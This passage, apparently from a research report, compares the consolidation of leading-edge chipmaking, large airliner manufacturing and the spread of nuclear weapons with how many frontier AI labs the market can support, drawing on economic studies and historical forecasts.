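These figures count companies regardless of output, so a firm with one small production line for its own products counts as much as Intel. WikiChip also includes companies that reached a node long after the leaders. HLMC, a Chinese foundry, was founded in 2010, and SkyWater started in 2017 by taking over a Cypress factory that was already on the list. Without those two, WikiChip's count at 130 nm would be 25. Late arrivals explain why WikiChip lists six makers at 14 nm while Thompson and Spanuth list only four.

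Some of the decline came from mergers. Hitachi and Mitsubishi combined most of their chip businesses to form Renesas, which stayed on the list for three more nodes. Even recent data are uncertain. The OECD found that Samsung's website listed eleven logic nodes, while a commercial database listed five, two of which weren't on Samsung's list. The evidence supports only a rough starting count of about two dozen firms, but the fall to three is clear.

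### Why the number fell

In 2017, a fab for the next node cost about $7 billion to build and equip, and developing the manufacturing process cost roughly as much again. According to **Moore's second law** (or Rock's law), the cost of a fab doubles every four years, which is a rise of 19% a year. Thompson and Spanuth give a lower figure of 11% a year over 25 years, or 13% with process development included, while chip sales grew by only 5% a year.

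Under the previous section's formula, N = √(S/F), the number of firms falls by about 3.6% a year if the fixed cost F grows by 13% a year and the market S by 5%. At that rate, an industry with 26 makers in 2002 would still have had 16 in 2015, but there were only four. Even if the number of firms had fallen in direct proportion to S/F, there would have been ten.

So rising costs explain only part of the decline. Thompson and Spanuth find it "very plausible" that rising costs caused the decline, and they show how the remaining firms paid for them. If the makers had split the market equally, each one's share would have grown from 4% to 25%, or by 14% a year. Together with the growth of the market, that was enough to cover the rising costs. But it doesn't explain why so many firms left so quickly. At least three other factors contributed.

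**Yield** is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and holds 100 chips. At a yield of 40%, each working chip costs $500, and at 80% it costs $250. Engineers raise the yield largely by making wafers and finding out what went wrong, so a maker with more orders tends to improve faster, which brings in more orders. This is a learning curve, which economists have studied closely in aircraft production. Samsung adopted a new transistor design in 2022, three years before Intel and TSMC. But its yields were so low and unpredictable that the first version was useful mainly for niche products such as cryptocurrency-mining chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*.

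Customers are also reluctant to split a design between makers. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that engineers design an AI chip for one particular node, using a kit of design information from the fab that will make it. Using a second maker means redesigning and retesting much of the chip. That is expensive, since the fixed cost of a specialised leading-edge chip was about $80 million in 2018. A weaker maker therefore can't count on a fifth of everybody's orders, and may get none.

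Finally, foundries made it much easier to stop manufacturing. In 1987, TSMC introduced the pure foundry, which had no chips of its own to sell. It started with older technology and grew by taking work that leading companies didn't want, as Paolo Gargini, formerly of Intel, told Communications of the ACM. By about 2000 it was close behind the leaders. A company that made only its own chips had to sell enough of them to keep its fab busy, whereas TSMC could combine orders from dozens of designers.

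Texas Instruments shows how a company could leave leading-edge manufacturing in stages. In early 2007, its executives said it would stop creating its own advanced digital process and develop new ones with its foundry partners, according to the trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor. It planned to build only as much capacity for advanced digital chips as it could keep fully busy, and to buy the rest. Foundries were already making about half of its advanced digital wafers. When a company did this, the foundries gained volume and the remaining owners of small fabs fell further behind. Companies could now stop manufacturing chips and still sell them, which is probably a large part of why the number of makers fell faster than the formula predicts.

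### Two companies that gave up

In October 2014, IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip factories in New York and Vermont. IBM (2014) told investors that it had "world-class technology" but "lacked scale". The factories mainly supplied IBM's own servers and storage products, and IBM sold some of their capacity to other companies. In 2013, the business lost about $700 million and had outside sales of $1.4 billion. IBM expected the next two nodes to need more capacity, new equipment and more difficult work on yields, so it took a charge of $4.7 billion and left chip manufacturing.

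Smith (2014), in *GlobalFoundries Acquires IBM's Semiconductor Manufacturing Business; IBM Bows Out*, adds that IBM had fallen behind TSMC and Samsung in releasing new nodes, and so struggled to win enough outside orders to fill its fabs. IBM kept its research division and made GlobalFoundries its exclusive supplier of 22, 14 and 10 nm server processors for ten years.

GlobalFoundries began in 2009 as the manufacturing arm of AMD, Intel's main rival in processors. Its owner, the Abu Dhabi government investment fund Mubadala, spent well over $20 billion on it in a decade. The company licensed Samsung's 14 nm process, skipped 10 nm and planned to start making 7 nm chips in 2018. At its leading-edge fab in Malta, New York, it installed machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength to print finer patterns.

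On August 27, 2018, GlobalFoundries put its 7 nm program "on hold indefinitely" (GlobalFoundries, 2018). Its chief executive, Tom Caulfield, said that fewer customers wanted the newest node because they were staying on each one longer to recover the cost of their designs. Gary Patton, the chief technology officer, told Samuel Moore that the leading edge had fewer customers, each new node needed less capacity, and research costs kept rising (*GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the "Bleeding Edge"*). Patton expected about 75% of the market to still be at 12 nm or above in 2022.

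In *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*, Shilov and Cutress (2018) report that Patton also said the process had no technical problems. They attribute the decision to the company's size. It had only one leading-edge fab, which was already full of 14 nm work. To spread the research costs over enough chips to compete with TSMC and Samsung, it would have needed another $10–15 billion from Mubadala, which wanted profits instead. It couldn't sell 7 nm and stop there either, because customers would have asked for 5 nm and then 3 nm. AMD had already designed its first 7 nm chip for TSMC. Gargini estimated that only a company with annual revenue of perhaps $30 billion or more could afford the leading edge, and GlobalFoundries had about $6 billion.

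The forecast about demand was only half right. Most chips still come from older nodes, and less than 5% of the world's manufacturing capacity was below 10 nm in 2019. But by 2022 TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm lines accounted for more than half of its sales, as Wong and Plummer report. GlobalFoundries' revenue in 2025 was $6.79 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, only about 10% more than in 2017. But with one fab and a reluctant owner, GlobalFoundries probably would not have won much of TSMC's business, so its decision may have been right even though there was demand for the newer chips.

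### Who can make the most advanced chips in late 2026

Three companies make chips at 2 nm or an equivalent node. Samsung started first, around mid-2025, although Tom's Hardware notes that its process may be a renamed version of an earlier one. Intel followed in November with 18A, on development lines in Oregon. TSMC began in December at two high-volume fabs in Taiwan.

The three firms are further apart than their start dates suggest. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung's best-performing chips still use a 4 nm process, and that Intel doesn't expect world-class yields on 18A until 2027. Apple, AMD, Nvidia, Qualcomm and even Intel buy chips from TSMC. Common estimates put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chip production at around 90%.

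Intel is trying to become a foundry for other companies. On November 18, 2026, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said it had signed the first outside customer for its 18A process (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). He didn't name the customer, which will use an improved version called 18A-P. The Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel hasn't explained how the new deal differs. The American government has a direct interest in Intel's success because it agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10%, largely in return for subsidies it had already promised.

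Japan's government is paying for much of Rapidus, a company that started in 2022 and aims to mass-produce 2 nm chips in 2027. Tom's Hardware says Rapidus has yet to prove itself as a leading-edge chipmaker.

SMIC is China's best hope of making leading-edge chips, but it has to work without EUV machines. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. SMIC instead uses the previous type of machine and prints the finest layers in several passes, which raises costs and lowers yields. TSMC had 7 nm chips in production by early 2018, while a 7 nm processor made by SMIC first appeared in a Huawei phone in August 2023, about five years later. WikiChip lists SMIC at 5 nm but not beyond.

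Three firms lead if a leader is any firm that started production within two years of the first, which is roughly the time between nodes. If a leader must also make leading-edge chips in large numbers with good yields, TSMC is the only clear one. A state that wants to know who could make a small number of advanced chips in an emergency should count three, but an AI company that wants a million of them next year has one realistic supplier.

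The lead has changed hands even within this small group. In March 2017, Feldman judged Intel to be at least one node ahead of its rivals. By August 2018, TSMC had passed Intel, which had delayed its 10 nm process until 2019, five years after its previous node. The delay wasn't due to a lack of money, since Intel had spent $25 billion on factories and research in 2017.

### Did policy cause the consolidation?

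A rival explanation is that governments and business conduct, rather than economies of scale, reduced the number of firms. Taiwan's government provided almost half of TSMC's starting capital. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, mainly for giving computer makers rebates on condition that they bought few or no processors from AMD. A court later annulled the fine because the Commission hadn't proved that the rebates could shut AMD out. AMD gave up its factories in 2009, and might have been able to fill them if it had sold more processors. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, instead describes the move from in-house factories to foundries as an efficient response to Rock's law.

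WikiChip's list allows only a rough test, but it is good evidence that scale was the main reason for the decline. The companies that left had different governments and different customers, but they all faced the same rise in costs. Intel's conduct doesn't easily explain why Sony, Sharp, Infineon and Texas Instruments left, since PC processors weren't their main business. American policy doesn't easily explain why ten Japanese companies and two European ones were on the list at 130 nm and none of them was left at 22 nm.

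Government policy helps explain which companies survived and where they are. Without Taiwan's early investment, the company that combined everyone's orders might have emerged elsewhere or later. Abu Dhabi's money kept GlobalFoundries competing at the leading edge for nearly ten years, and export controls are a large part of why SMIC is so far behind. Public support may also be increasing the number of leaders now. Without it, Intel might have given up leading-edge manufacturing, and the market might have left only two makers, or even one.

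Thompson and Spanuth calculated in 2018 that, if costs and sales kept growing at the same rates, the leading edge would have room for only one maker sometime between 2026 and 2032. They didn't expect this to happen, because they thought the trends couldn't continue and makers would have to release new nodes less often. Intel had already moved from a two-year cycle to a three-year one. Slowing down lets a maker cut its fixed cost per year without leaving the market, which simple extrapolations tend to miss.

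### How far frontier AI resembles chipmaking

The cost of training a frontier model has roughly tripled each year, while the cost of a new chip node has grown 13% a year. But chipmakers came under pressure because their costs grew faster than their sales. The leading AI labs' revenue has so far grown about as fast as training costs, so they have faced less of this pressure. If AI revenue growth slowed to 5% a year while training costs kept rising, chipmaking would be a much better guide to frontier AI. Even then, consolidation could be slow, since the number of leading-edge chipmakers took more than a decade to fall from about two dozen to four.

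The two industries are also directly connected, because TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that AI developers use, including Nvidia's and Google's. Chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found breakdowns. TSMC's position raises costs for all of them but doesn't by itself favour one lab, since TSMC sells to any customer that can pay and that export rules allow. It has never competed with its customers, which was a large part of its appeal. AI labs, by contrast, rent their models to software companies and also sell products that compete with those companies, so some customers have a reason to keep a second supplier in business.

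Switching suppliers is also easier in AI than in chipmaking. A software company can often move from one lab's model to another's by changing some code and repeating its tests, whereas a chip designer that changes manufacturers has to redo much of the design. A lab that falls slightly behind is therefore less likely than a chipmaker to lose a customer for years.

The comparison between chips and AI is weakest on how long followers take to catch up. SMIC needed about five years to match TSMC's 7 nm process, while Moonshot is only about three months behind the best public AI model. New companies also catch up faster in AI. xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, but Rapidus is still trying to reach mass production after four years.

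One reason is that much of what a chipmaker knows is tacit. It consists of thousands of adjustments that engineers have learned on particular machines, and it is hard to write down or buy. ICLE observes that "money alone cannot conjure the know-how", and Intel's trouble with 10 nm is an example. A company can get around this with the leader's help, as GlobalFoundries did when it licensed Samsung's 14 nm process. AI labs also have tacit knowledge, such as how to run a large training job, but their engineers often change employers and can start using what they know within weeks. A finished model is also easier to copy than a working fab because it is a file.

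Chipmaking also depends on suppliers that nobody can replace. ASML is the only source of EUV machines, so one government's export decision can keep another country years behind. The only comparable equipment needed to train a model is the chips themselves. They are scarce and the United States restricts their sale, but a lab that can't get the best ones can use more of an older kind, rent some abroad or find a more efficient method. Chinese labs are months behind the American leaders, even though Chinese fabs are years behind TSMC.

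## Large commercial aircraft: how two makers came to share the market

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all of the world's large airliners (jets with more than 100 seats). Chipmaking shrank to three leaders while costs grew faster than sales. The number of airliner makers also fell, but a second maker exists because European governments paid for it. Baldwin and Krugman (1988) concluded in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* that the world never had room for more than two makers of closely competing planes, and perhaps for only one without government help.

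### How three American makers became one

American companies built 7,082 of the 8,443 large Western passenger jets delivered between 1958 and 1984. At the start of the 1970s, the three American makers were Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed. Boeing had just introduced the 747, the first wide-body (a jet with two aisles), and no other plane was close to it in size. Lockheed's L-1011 and McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 were smaller, three-engine jets, so alike that they split a market too small for both.

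Lockheed nearly failed before it delivered its first L-1011. Its engine supplier, Rolls-Royce, went bankrupt in 1971, and the American government guaranteed $250 million of loans to keep Lockheed going. Lockheed built 250 of the planes by 1984. *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (Benkard, 2004) shows that Lockheed sold them for less than the variable cost of building them for essentially the whole production run. The company lost about $2.5 billion on production and another $2.5 billion on development, and then left the airliner business.

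Selling at a loss for 14 years made more sense for Lockheed than leaving the market, because each plane it built made later ones cheaper to build and there was always a reasonable chance that demand would recover. Benkard's model of the wide-body market, in which firms decide each year what to launch, how much to build and whether to quit, roughly reproduces Lockheed's behaviour. A market can therefore go on for a long time with more firms than it can support profitably.

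McDonnell Douglas lasted longer. It stopped making the DC-10 in 1984, then restarted on a small scale because it could also sell a military version, and it kept selling a single-aisle jet, the MD-80. But a successful airliner stays on sale for only about twenty years, and then its maker has to risk the company on a new one. McDonnell Douglas mostly updated its old designs, and in 1996 it dropped its plan for a new large jet. Boeing agreed to buy the company that December. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, allowed the merger in 1997 because it found that airlines no longer considered McDonnell Douglas a serious alternative for new planes. The market already had only two real competitors before the merger.

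### A second maker paid for by governments

In 1965 the French, British and German governments set up a working group on a wide-body airliner, and two years later they agreed to pay its full development cost, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. They expected to spend $532 million, or about $4.7 billion in today's money. American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing* points out that no private investors were ready to finance a direct competitor to Boeing. The partners created Airbus Industrie in 1970.

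Airbus delivered its first plane, the A300, in 1974, but only 57 by the end of 1978. A private company might well have given up, but Airbus could wait because its governments lent it money that it had to repay only if the planes made a profit. Taxpayers therefore carried most of the risk. Deliveries then rose to more than 40 a year.

Money wasn't the only reason for Airbus's success. Works in Progress gives most of the credit to the company's attention to what airlines wanted, and the economist Gernot Klepper describes a "window" in the market that opened in the 1970s. The A300 was smaller than the American wide-bodies and carried more people than the single-aisle jets, at a lower running cost. It had no close rival until Boeing delivered the 767 in 1982, a follow time of eight years from the A300's first delivery.

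### Why a plane has to sell in the hundreds

Boeing spent almost eight years and more than $15 billion on the 787 before it sold one, according to ITIF (2018), an American think tank. The first planes of a new model are also very expensive to build, because workers are still learning the job.

In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright noticed that the labour and materials needed for each plane fell in a regular way as a factory built more of them. This is the **learning curve**:

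c(n) = c(1) × n^(−b)

Here c(n) is the cost of building the nth plane, and b measures how fast workers learn. In Wright's estimates, each doubling of total output cut the cost by 20%, so 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

| Plane | Cost compared with the first |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 80% |
| 10th | 48% |
| 100th | 23% |
| 1,000th | 11% |

Suppose a plane costs $15 billion to develop, the first one costs $500 million to build, and airlines pay $100 million each. (Only the development cost is close to a real figure.) The maker then loses money on each of the first 148 planes. It has to sell about 875 to recover everything it has spent, ignoring interest. If competition pushes the price down to $90 million, the maker has to sell about 1,120.

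Suppose airlines want 1,500 planes of this kind over the life of the design. At $100 million each, a single maker makes a profit of about $30 billion, while two makers that split the orders lose about $5 billion each. Two makers do worse than the free-entry formula for fixed costs implies, because splitting the market also raises each firm's production cost per plane.

Few wide-bodies sell in such numbers. By the late 1990s, only the 747 had passed 1,000. Airbus delivered 251 of its giant A380s before ending production in 2021, almost the same number as Lockheed built of the L-1011.

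### What Lockheed forgot

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's records of the labour that went into 238 of the 250 L-1011s. At first, the hours per plane fell as output grew, following the textbook learning curve. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose again, although Lockheed's total output was still growing.

Benkard's explanation is that a company loses experience as well as gaining it. In his model,

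E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

where E(t) is the company's experience at the start of month t, q is the number of planes it built in a month, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. With no forgetting, δ would be 1. Benkard's estimate is 0.96, which means that only 61% of experience is left after a year. This version fits both the fall in hours and the later rise, whereas a strike in 1977 and changes in the price of materials explain very little.

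Conditions at Lockheed made it easy to lose production experience. Its output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, so it laid people off and often couldn't get them back. Its union contract also let senior workers move into better jobs as they opened up, and a single vacancy could shift as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. In 1978 Lockheed added a shorter version of the L-1011, and only about 70% of its experience carried over. The first of these took about 25% more labour than a standard L-1011 would have.

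Forgetting partly helps a new company. Boeing's experience building planes in the 1970s no longer gives it much of an advantage, so an entrant has less to catch up on than the simple curve implies. But forgetting also makes costs depend heavily on current output. At a steady rate of output, experience levels off at q/(1 − δ), which is 25 months' worth of planes. Benkard found that doubling this experience cuts labour per plane by about 35%. A maker with half its rival's output would therefore need about 55% more labour per plane until its orders caught up. On the simple curve, a slow producer could eventually lower its costs just by continuing to build planes.

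These estimates come from one plane and leave out engines and other parts that Lockheed bought, but they suggest why a small third maker is in a weak position.

### Why airlines keep two makers in business

Airlines have a strong interest in keeping a second supplier. In Baldwin and Krugman's simulation, Boeing charges about 40% more for the 767 if Airbus doesn't exist. Airlines negotiate each large order separately, including financing and spare parts, so a believable threat to switch can save them a lot of money. The British airline easyJet flew only Boeings until 2002, when it ordered 120 planes from Airbus. Both makers also have thousands of unfilled orders, so neither could supply every airline alone.

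But an individual airline often saves money by buying from just one maker. A pilot trained on the Boeing 737 can't fly an Airbus A320 without training for that type, and a mixed fleet needs two sets of simulators and spare parts. Training costs matter enough that Boeing promised Southwest, which flies only 737s, a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required simulator training for pilots moving to the new 737 MAX.

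Buyers won't necessarily keep two suppliers in business, because each airline benefits from Airbus's survival whether or not it buys from Airbus. In 1996 and 1997, American, Delta and Continental all agreed to buy only from Boeing for 20 years. The European Commission allowed Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas only after Boeing promised not to enforce the exclusivity terms.

All these costs are worse for a newcomer. It needs mechanics and parts at airports around the world before it has many planes to spread the expense over, and airlines have to train pilots for a type that might go out of production. It also has to prove to regulators, through analysis and tests, that the plane is safe. This certification takes years even for an experienced company. Boeing's 777X first flew in January 2020, and in October 2025 Boeing postponed its first delivery to 2027.

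### Two attempts to become the third maker

Bombardier, a Canadian maker of business and regional jets, launched the C Series in 2008. It had 100 to 150 seats, slightly fewer than most of the planes Boeing and Airbus were selling. Bombardier expected to spend about $3.4 billion on development, but the cost rose above $5 billion and the plane entered service more than two years late, in 2016. The government of Quebec put in $1 billion to keep the program alive.

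Airlines liked the plane, which burned much less fuel than older jets of its size, and Delta ordered 75. Boeing then complained to the American government that Bombardier was selling the planes for about $20 million each when they cost $33 million to build. Because of the learning curve, early planes nearly always cost more to build than they sell for, and a 1979 trade agreement made some allowance for this, as Benkard notes in his study of the wide-body market. The Commerce Department nevertheless decided on duties of almost 300%. A separate trade body threw out the case in January 2018 because Boeing hadn't been harmed, but by then Bombardier had agreed to give Airbus a majority stake in the program for no cash. Airbus renamed the plane the A220, and Bombardier sold its remaining stake in 2020.

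On technology alone, Bombardier was a leader in 2016, having matched the best in the world in its size class. But it couldn't afford to stay in the market. It had neither enough money to survive the early losses nor a large base of customers who already trusted it to be around in twenty years.

COMAC, a Chinese state-owned company, doesn't have to worry about money in the same way. Its C919, which is about the size of an A320, first flew in 2017, and Chinese regulators certified it in 2022. COMAC had delivered 43 by the end of September 2026, nearly all to China's three largest airlines, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026). The planes average 3.2 flights a day, compared with 3.7 for the A320. That is a respectable figure, so reliability doesn't seem to be the problem.

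COMAC has struggled to produce the C919 in large numbers. It has delivered about one a month since December 2022, whereas Airbus delivers about 50 A320-family jets a month. If Benkard's findings apply, COMAC can't bring the labour it needs per plane close to Airbus's level at that rate. CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* reports that COMAC's deliveries have fallen 35% this year, as trade tensions between China and the United States restricted its access to Western engines and avionics (a plane's electronic systems).

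The C919's engines come from a joint venture between GE and the French company Safran, and the US government suspended exports of them for several weeks in 2025. A Chinese engine is in development, but CAPA notes that switching to Chinese parts might make it harder to win customers abroad, who also want dependable maintenance and supplies. In April 2025, the head of Europe's aviation regulator expected European certification to take another three to six years.

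The first A320 with the same generation of engine entered service in 2016, so COMAC arguably followed about six or seven years later. But COMAC did not match Airbus independently, since it depends on foreign companies for the hardest part. China's large home market could keep the C919 in production for decades without making COMAC a third leader.

### Can a subsidy change the number of makers?

Airbus became the standard example in **strategic trade theory**, the study of when a government can gain by helping its own firm against a foreign one. Barbara Spencer and James Brander developed much of the theory. *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983) explains why a government might subsidise research or exports in an industry with few firms.

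Suppose Boeing and Airbus are each deciding whether to build the same kind of plane, and the market has room for only one.

| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing builds** | Each loses $1bn | Boeing earns $10bn |
| **Boeing stays out** | Airbus earns $10bn | Neither earns anything |

If Boeing has a head start, Airbus should stay out. But if Europe promises Airbus $2 billion to build the plane, Airbus profits from building it whatever Boeing does. Boeing can see this, so it stays out to avoid a loss. Airbus then earns $10 billion plus the subsidy, and Europe gains far more than it spends.

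This depends on Boeing staying out, but with the A300 it didn't. Baldwin and Krugman therefore modelled a subsidy that turns a monopoly into a duopoly. They fitted the model to prices and market shares in 1984, assuming that each design cost $1.5 billion to set up. In the model, Airbus loses about $1.5 billion on the A300 (in 1974 dollars), which European taxpayers cover. European airlines and passengers gain almost exactly as much from cheaper planes, so Europe roughly breaks even. Boeing's profit on the 767 falls from $6.3 billion to $1 billion, and the United States as a whole loses about $3 billion. The rest of the world gets cheaper planes without paying for the subsidy.

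The result for Europe is fragile. If airlines' demand is less sensitive to price than Baldwin and Krugman assumed, the subsidy shrinks to $300 million and European customers gain nearly $2 billion. Two economists criticised the study in comments published with it. Richard Harris objected that Baldwin and Krugman had inferred the size of the subsidy instead of measuring it, and had treated Boeing as unsubsidised despite its military contracts. Catherine Mann argued that second-hand planes and other models would have limited Boeing's prices, and that McDonnell Douglas might have built a rival if Airbus hadn't. Her point about McDonnell Douglas matters most for counting firms, because it suggests the subsidy may have affected who the second maker was more than whether there was one. But McDonnell Douglas had just lost so much money on the DC-10 that another wide-body seems unlikely.

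ITIF objects to subsidised competitors because, if Airbus and COMAC take sales from Boeing, Boeing must spread a $15 billion development cost over fewer planes and will invest less in its next design. Benkard's market model gives this some support, since a legal cap on any firm's market share would make buyers worse off. But in the same model, a monopolist with no threat of entry is much worse for society than competition. Irwin and Pavcnik, in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, estimate that plane prices rose by about 3.7% after the United States and Europe agreed in 1992 to limit subsidies, so airlines had evidently been getting some of the benefit of those subsidies.

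Subsidies can also start a trade war. The United States and the EU accused each other of illegal support at the World Trade Organization in 2004, and the tariffs that followed covered about $11.5 billion of goods until a truce in 2021. In June 2026 the European Investment Bank agreed to lend Airbus €3 billion ($3.4 billion) for research and development. In October the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, warned that the loan might break the truce (Rogelberg, 2026, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*). The EU says it remains committed to the deal (Naharnet, 2026, *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk*).

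### What carries over to frontier AI

AI labs and aircraft makers both spend billions before they know whether customers will want the product. Lockheed kept going through 14 years of losses, so we shouldn't assume that an unprofitable lab will soon quit. It may be reasonable for a lab to continue if leaving means giving up its chance at a much larger market, though a reasonable decision to continue can still end badly, as Lockheed's did.

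States also care about both industries, and Airbus shows that a group of governments can create a leader where private investors wouldn't. Doing the same in AI would be harder in one respect, because Europe could pay for an aircraft design and then sell it for twenty years, whereas the best AI model usually loses its place within months. The A300's $1.5 billion subsidy is worth around $10 billion today, about what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter of 2026. A government that wanted its own frontier lab would have to keep paying at roughly that rate until the lab had enough customers.

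Short product cycles also make failure easier to recover from. Meta could release a disappointing model and try again the next year, but one unsuccessful wide-body ended Lockheed's airliner business. This should allow more AI labs to stay near the frontier, if they can raise the money for another attempt.

Aircraft and AI differ most clearly in their learning curves. An aircraft maker's cost per plane falls as it builds more of them, so a company with few orders is stuck with high costs. An AI model's thousandth answer costs about as much as its first. That cost falls when engineers write better software or buy better chips, and a lab with few customers can do both. Large labs have some advantages, such as keeping their chips busier, but these are much smaller than Airbus's advantage over COMAC.

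AI models also don't need years of certification, as airliners do. A new lab can sell a model around the world soon after training it, and customers can try it without the pilot retraining and spare parts that an airline needs for a new aircraft. If governments required lengthy safety approval for each frontier model, entry would become slower and more expensive, and aircraft would become a better guide to the number of AI leaders.

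## Nuclear weapons: why nine states have them and not twenty-five

The number of chipmakers and aircraft makers fell because sales couldn't pay for all of them. Nuclear weapons have no such market, so the number of states that have them depends on which governments want a bomb, which can build one, and which ones other governments stop. Nine states have them 81 years after the first test, far fewer than most experts once expected.

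### Who built the bomb, and when

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish research institute SIPRI, gives the year of each state's first nuclear test and estimates how many warheads it had in January 2026, including retired ones. Israel and South Africa never acknowledged a test, so the dates below for them are common estimates of when they first had a usable weapon.

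| State | First test or weapon | Years after 1945 | Warheads | Main outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | | 5,042 | British scientists |
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 1949 | 4 | 5,420 | Stolen American design |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 7 | 225 | Work on the American project |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 370 | Little |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 620 | Soviet aid until 1960 |
| Israel | About 1967 | 22 | 90 | French reactor |
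| India | 1974 | 29 | 190 | Canadian reactor |
| South Africa | About 1980 | 35 | 0 | Some foreign technology |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 53 | 170 | Stolen European designs, Chinese aid |
| North Korea | 2006 | 61 | 60 | Soviet training |

The median follow time is 22 years, but that overstates how hard the bomb was to build, because many governments waited years before they tried. Britain decided in January 1947 to build a bomb and tested one less than six years later. France took just over five years from decision to test, and China just under ten. Few of the followers worked alone, so these times also reflect how fast nuclear secrets spread.

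The dates depend on what counts as having the bomb. The traditional marker is a first test. Hymans's *When Does a State Become a ‘Nuclear Weapon State’?* notes that analysts have increasingly used the point at which a state has enough fissile material (the explosive ingredient) for one weapon. This marker would give Pakistan and North Korea earlier dates. Applied strictly, it would also make Japan a nuclear state, since Japan keeps more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, enough for about a thousand bombs.

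South Africa is the only state that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six, took them apart around 1990 and announced this in 1993. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited thousands of warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. All three had sent the warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. They have no follow time because they never built a bomb.

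If leading means having an arsenal close to the largest, only two states lead. Russia and the United States have 10,462 of the world's 12,187 warheads, or 86%, and China is third with 5%. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other state. But even if it had 1,000 warheads in 2030, that would be about a quarter of the usable stockpile that Russia or the United States has now, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Warhead counts exaggerate the difference in power, because even 60 warheads can make other states very reluctant to invade.

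### Forecasts of many more nuclear states

On March 21, 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned reporters that the world could have 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a review of six decades of nuclear forecasts, compares this warning with a memo Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had sent Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara wrote that at least eight more states might get the bomb within ten years, and more after that as it became two to five times cheaper to produce.

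The eight states on McNamara's list were China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had nuclear weapons ten years later. India and South Africa built them afterwards, and the other four never did. McNamara had also rated each state's motivation to build a bomb, a factor Kennedy didn't mention. He rated it "high" for China, "moderate to high" for Israel and "moderate" for West Germany, and thought it was low or unclear for the other five. These ratings were a better guide than the list, though Egypt, which he rated the same as Israel, never built a bomb.

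Simply extending the past rate would have beaten both of them. Three states had followed the United States in the 18 years before Kennedy spoke. At that rate, about three more would have had the bomb by the end of 1979. China, Israel and India did, and South Africa finished its first weapon at around that time. Three events are too few to estimate a rate reliably, so this success is partly luck. Still, Kennedy's figure required at least eleven new nuclear states in 17 years, and he would have needed a strong reason to expect the rate to rise that much.

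Yusuf's main explanation is that early forecasters treated technology as the driving factor and neglected intent. In 1960, the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of industry and technology to identify 12 countries that could make a few plutonium bombs within five years. Of those, only France, China and India ever built any. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in the same year that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it could. But Canada had not built one, though two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, estimated that it had probably been able to since 1957.

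In 1962, Beaton and Maddox assessed ten countries, noting separately when each could build a bomb and how inclined it was to do so. They judged that only China and West Germany leaned towards having nuclear weapons, and argued that the right incentives could hold the others back. They were wrong about India and Israel but right about most of the list. Beaton changed his mind after China tested a bomb in 1964, and in 1966 he thought there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. India's test in 1974 had a similar effect on the CIA, which named ten more countries with the potential and incentives to build nuclear explosives. Two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, later built them.

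A related mistake was to expect chain reactions, in which each new nuclear state would frighten its neighbours into acquiring weapons too. In 1977, two American analysts, Lewis Dunn and William Overholt, outlined five possible chains, one of them running from India through Pakistan, Iran and the Arab states to Brazil and Argentina. Pakistan did follow India, but the chain stopped there. *Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) blames a "proliferation paradigm", a view of history that American experts and officials applied to both the nuclear past and the future. When experts assume that nuclear weapons naturally spread, they have little reason to study the countries that decided against them.

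Forecasters were also sometimes too optimistic. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Almost nobody expected India to test again in 1998. American intelligence improved with practice. In the 1950s it wrongly judged at least twice that seven countries, including Canada and Japan, wanted the bomb, but in the 1960s it was right about those countries much more often.

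The experts overestimated how many states would get a bomb, but they were right about how many would have the largest arsenals. Virtually none of them thought a newcomer would match the two superpowers, mainly because long-range missiles and bombers were so expensive. No newcomer has done so in the more than sixty years since.

### How hard is it to build one?

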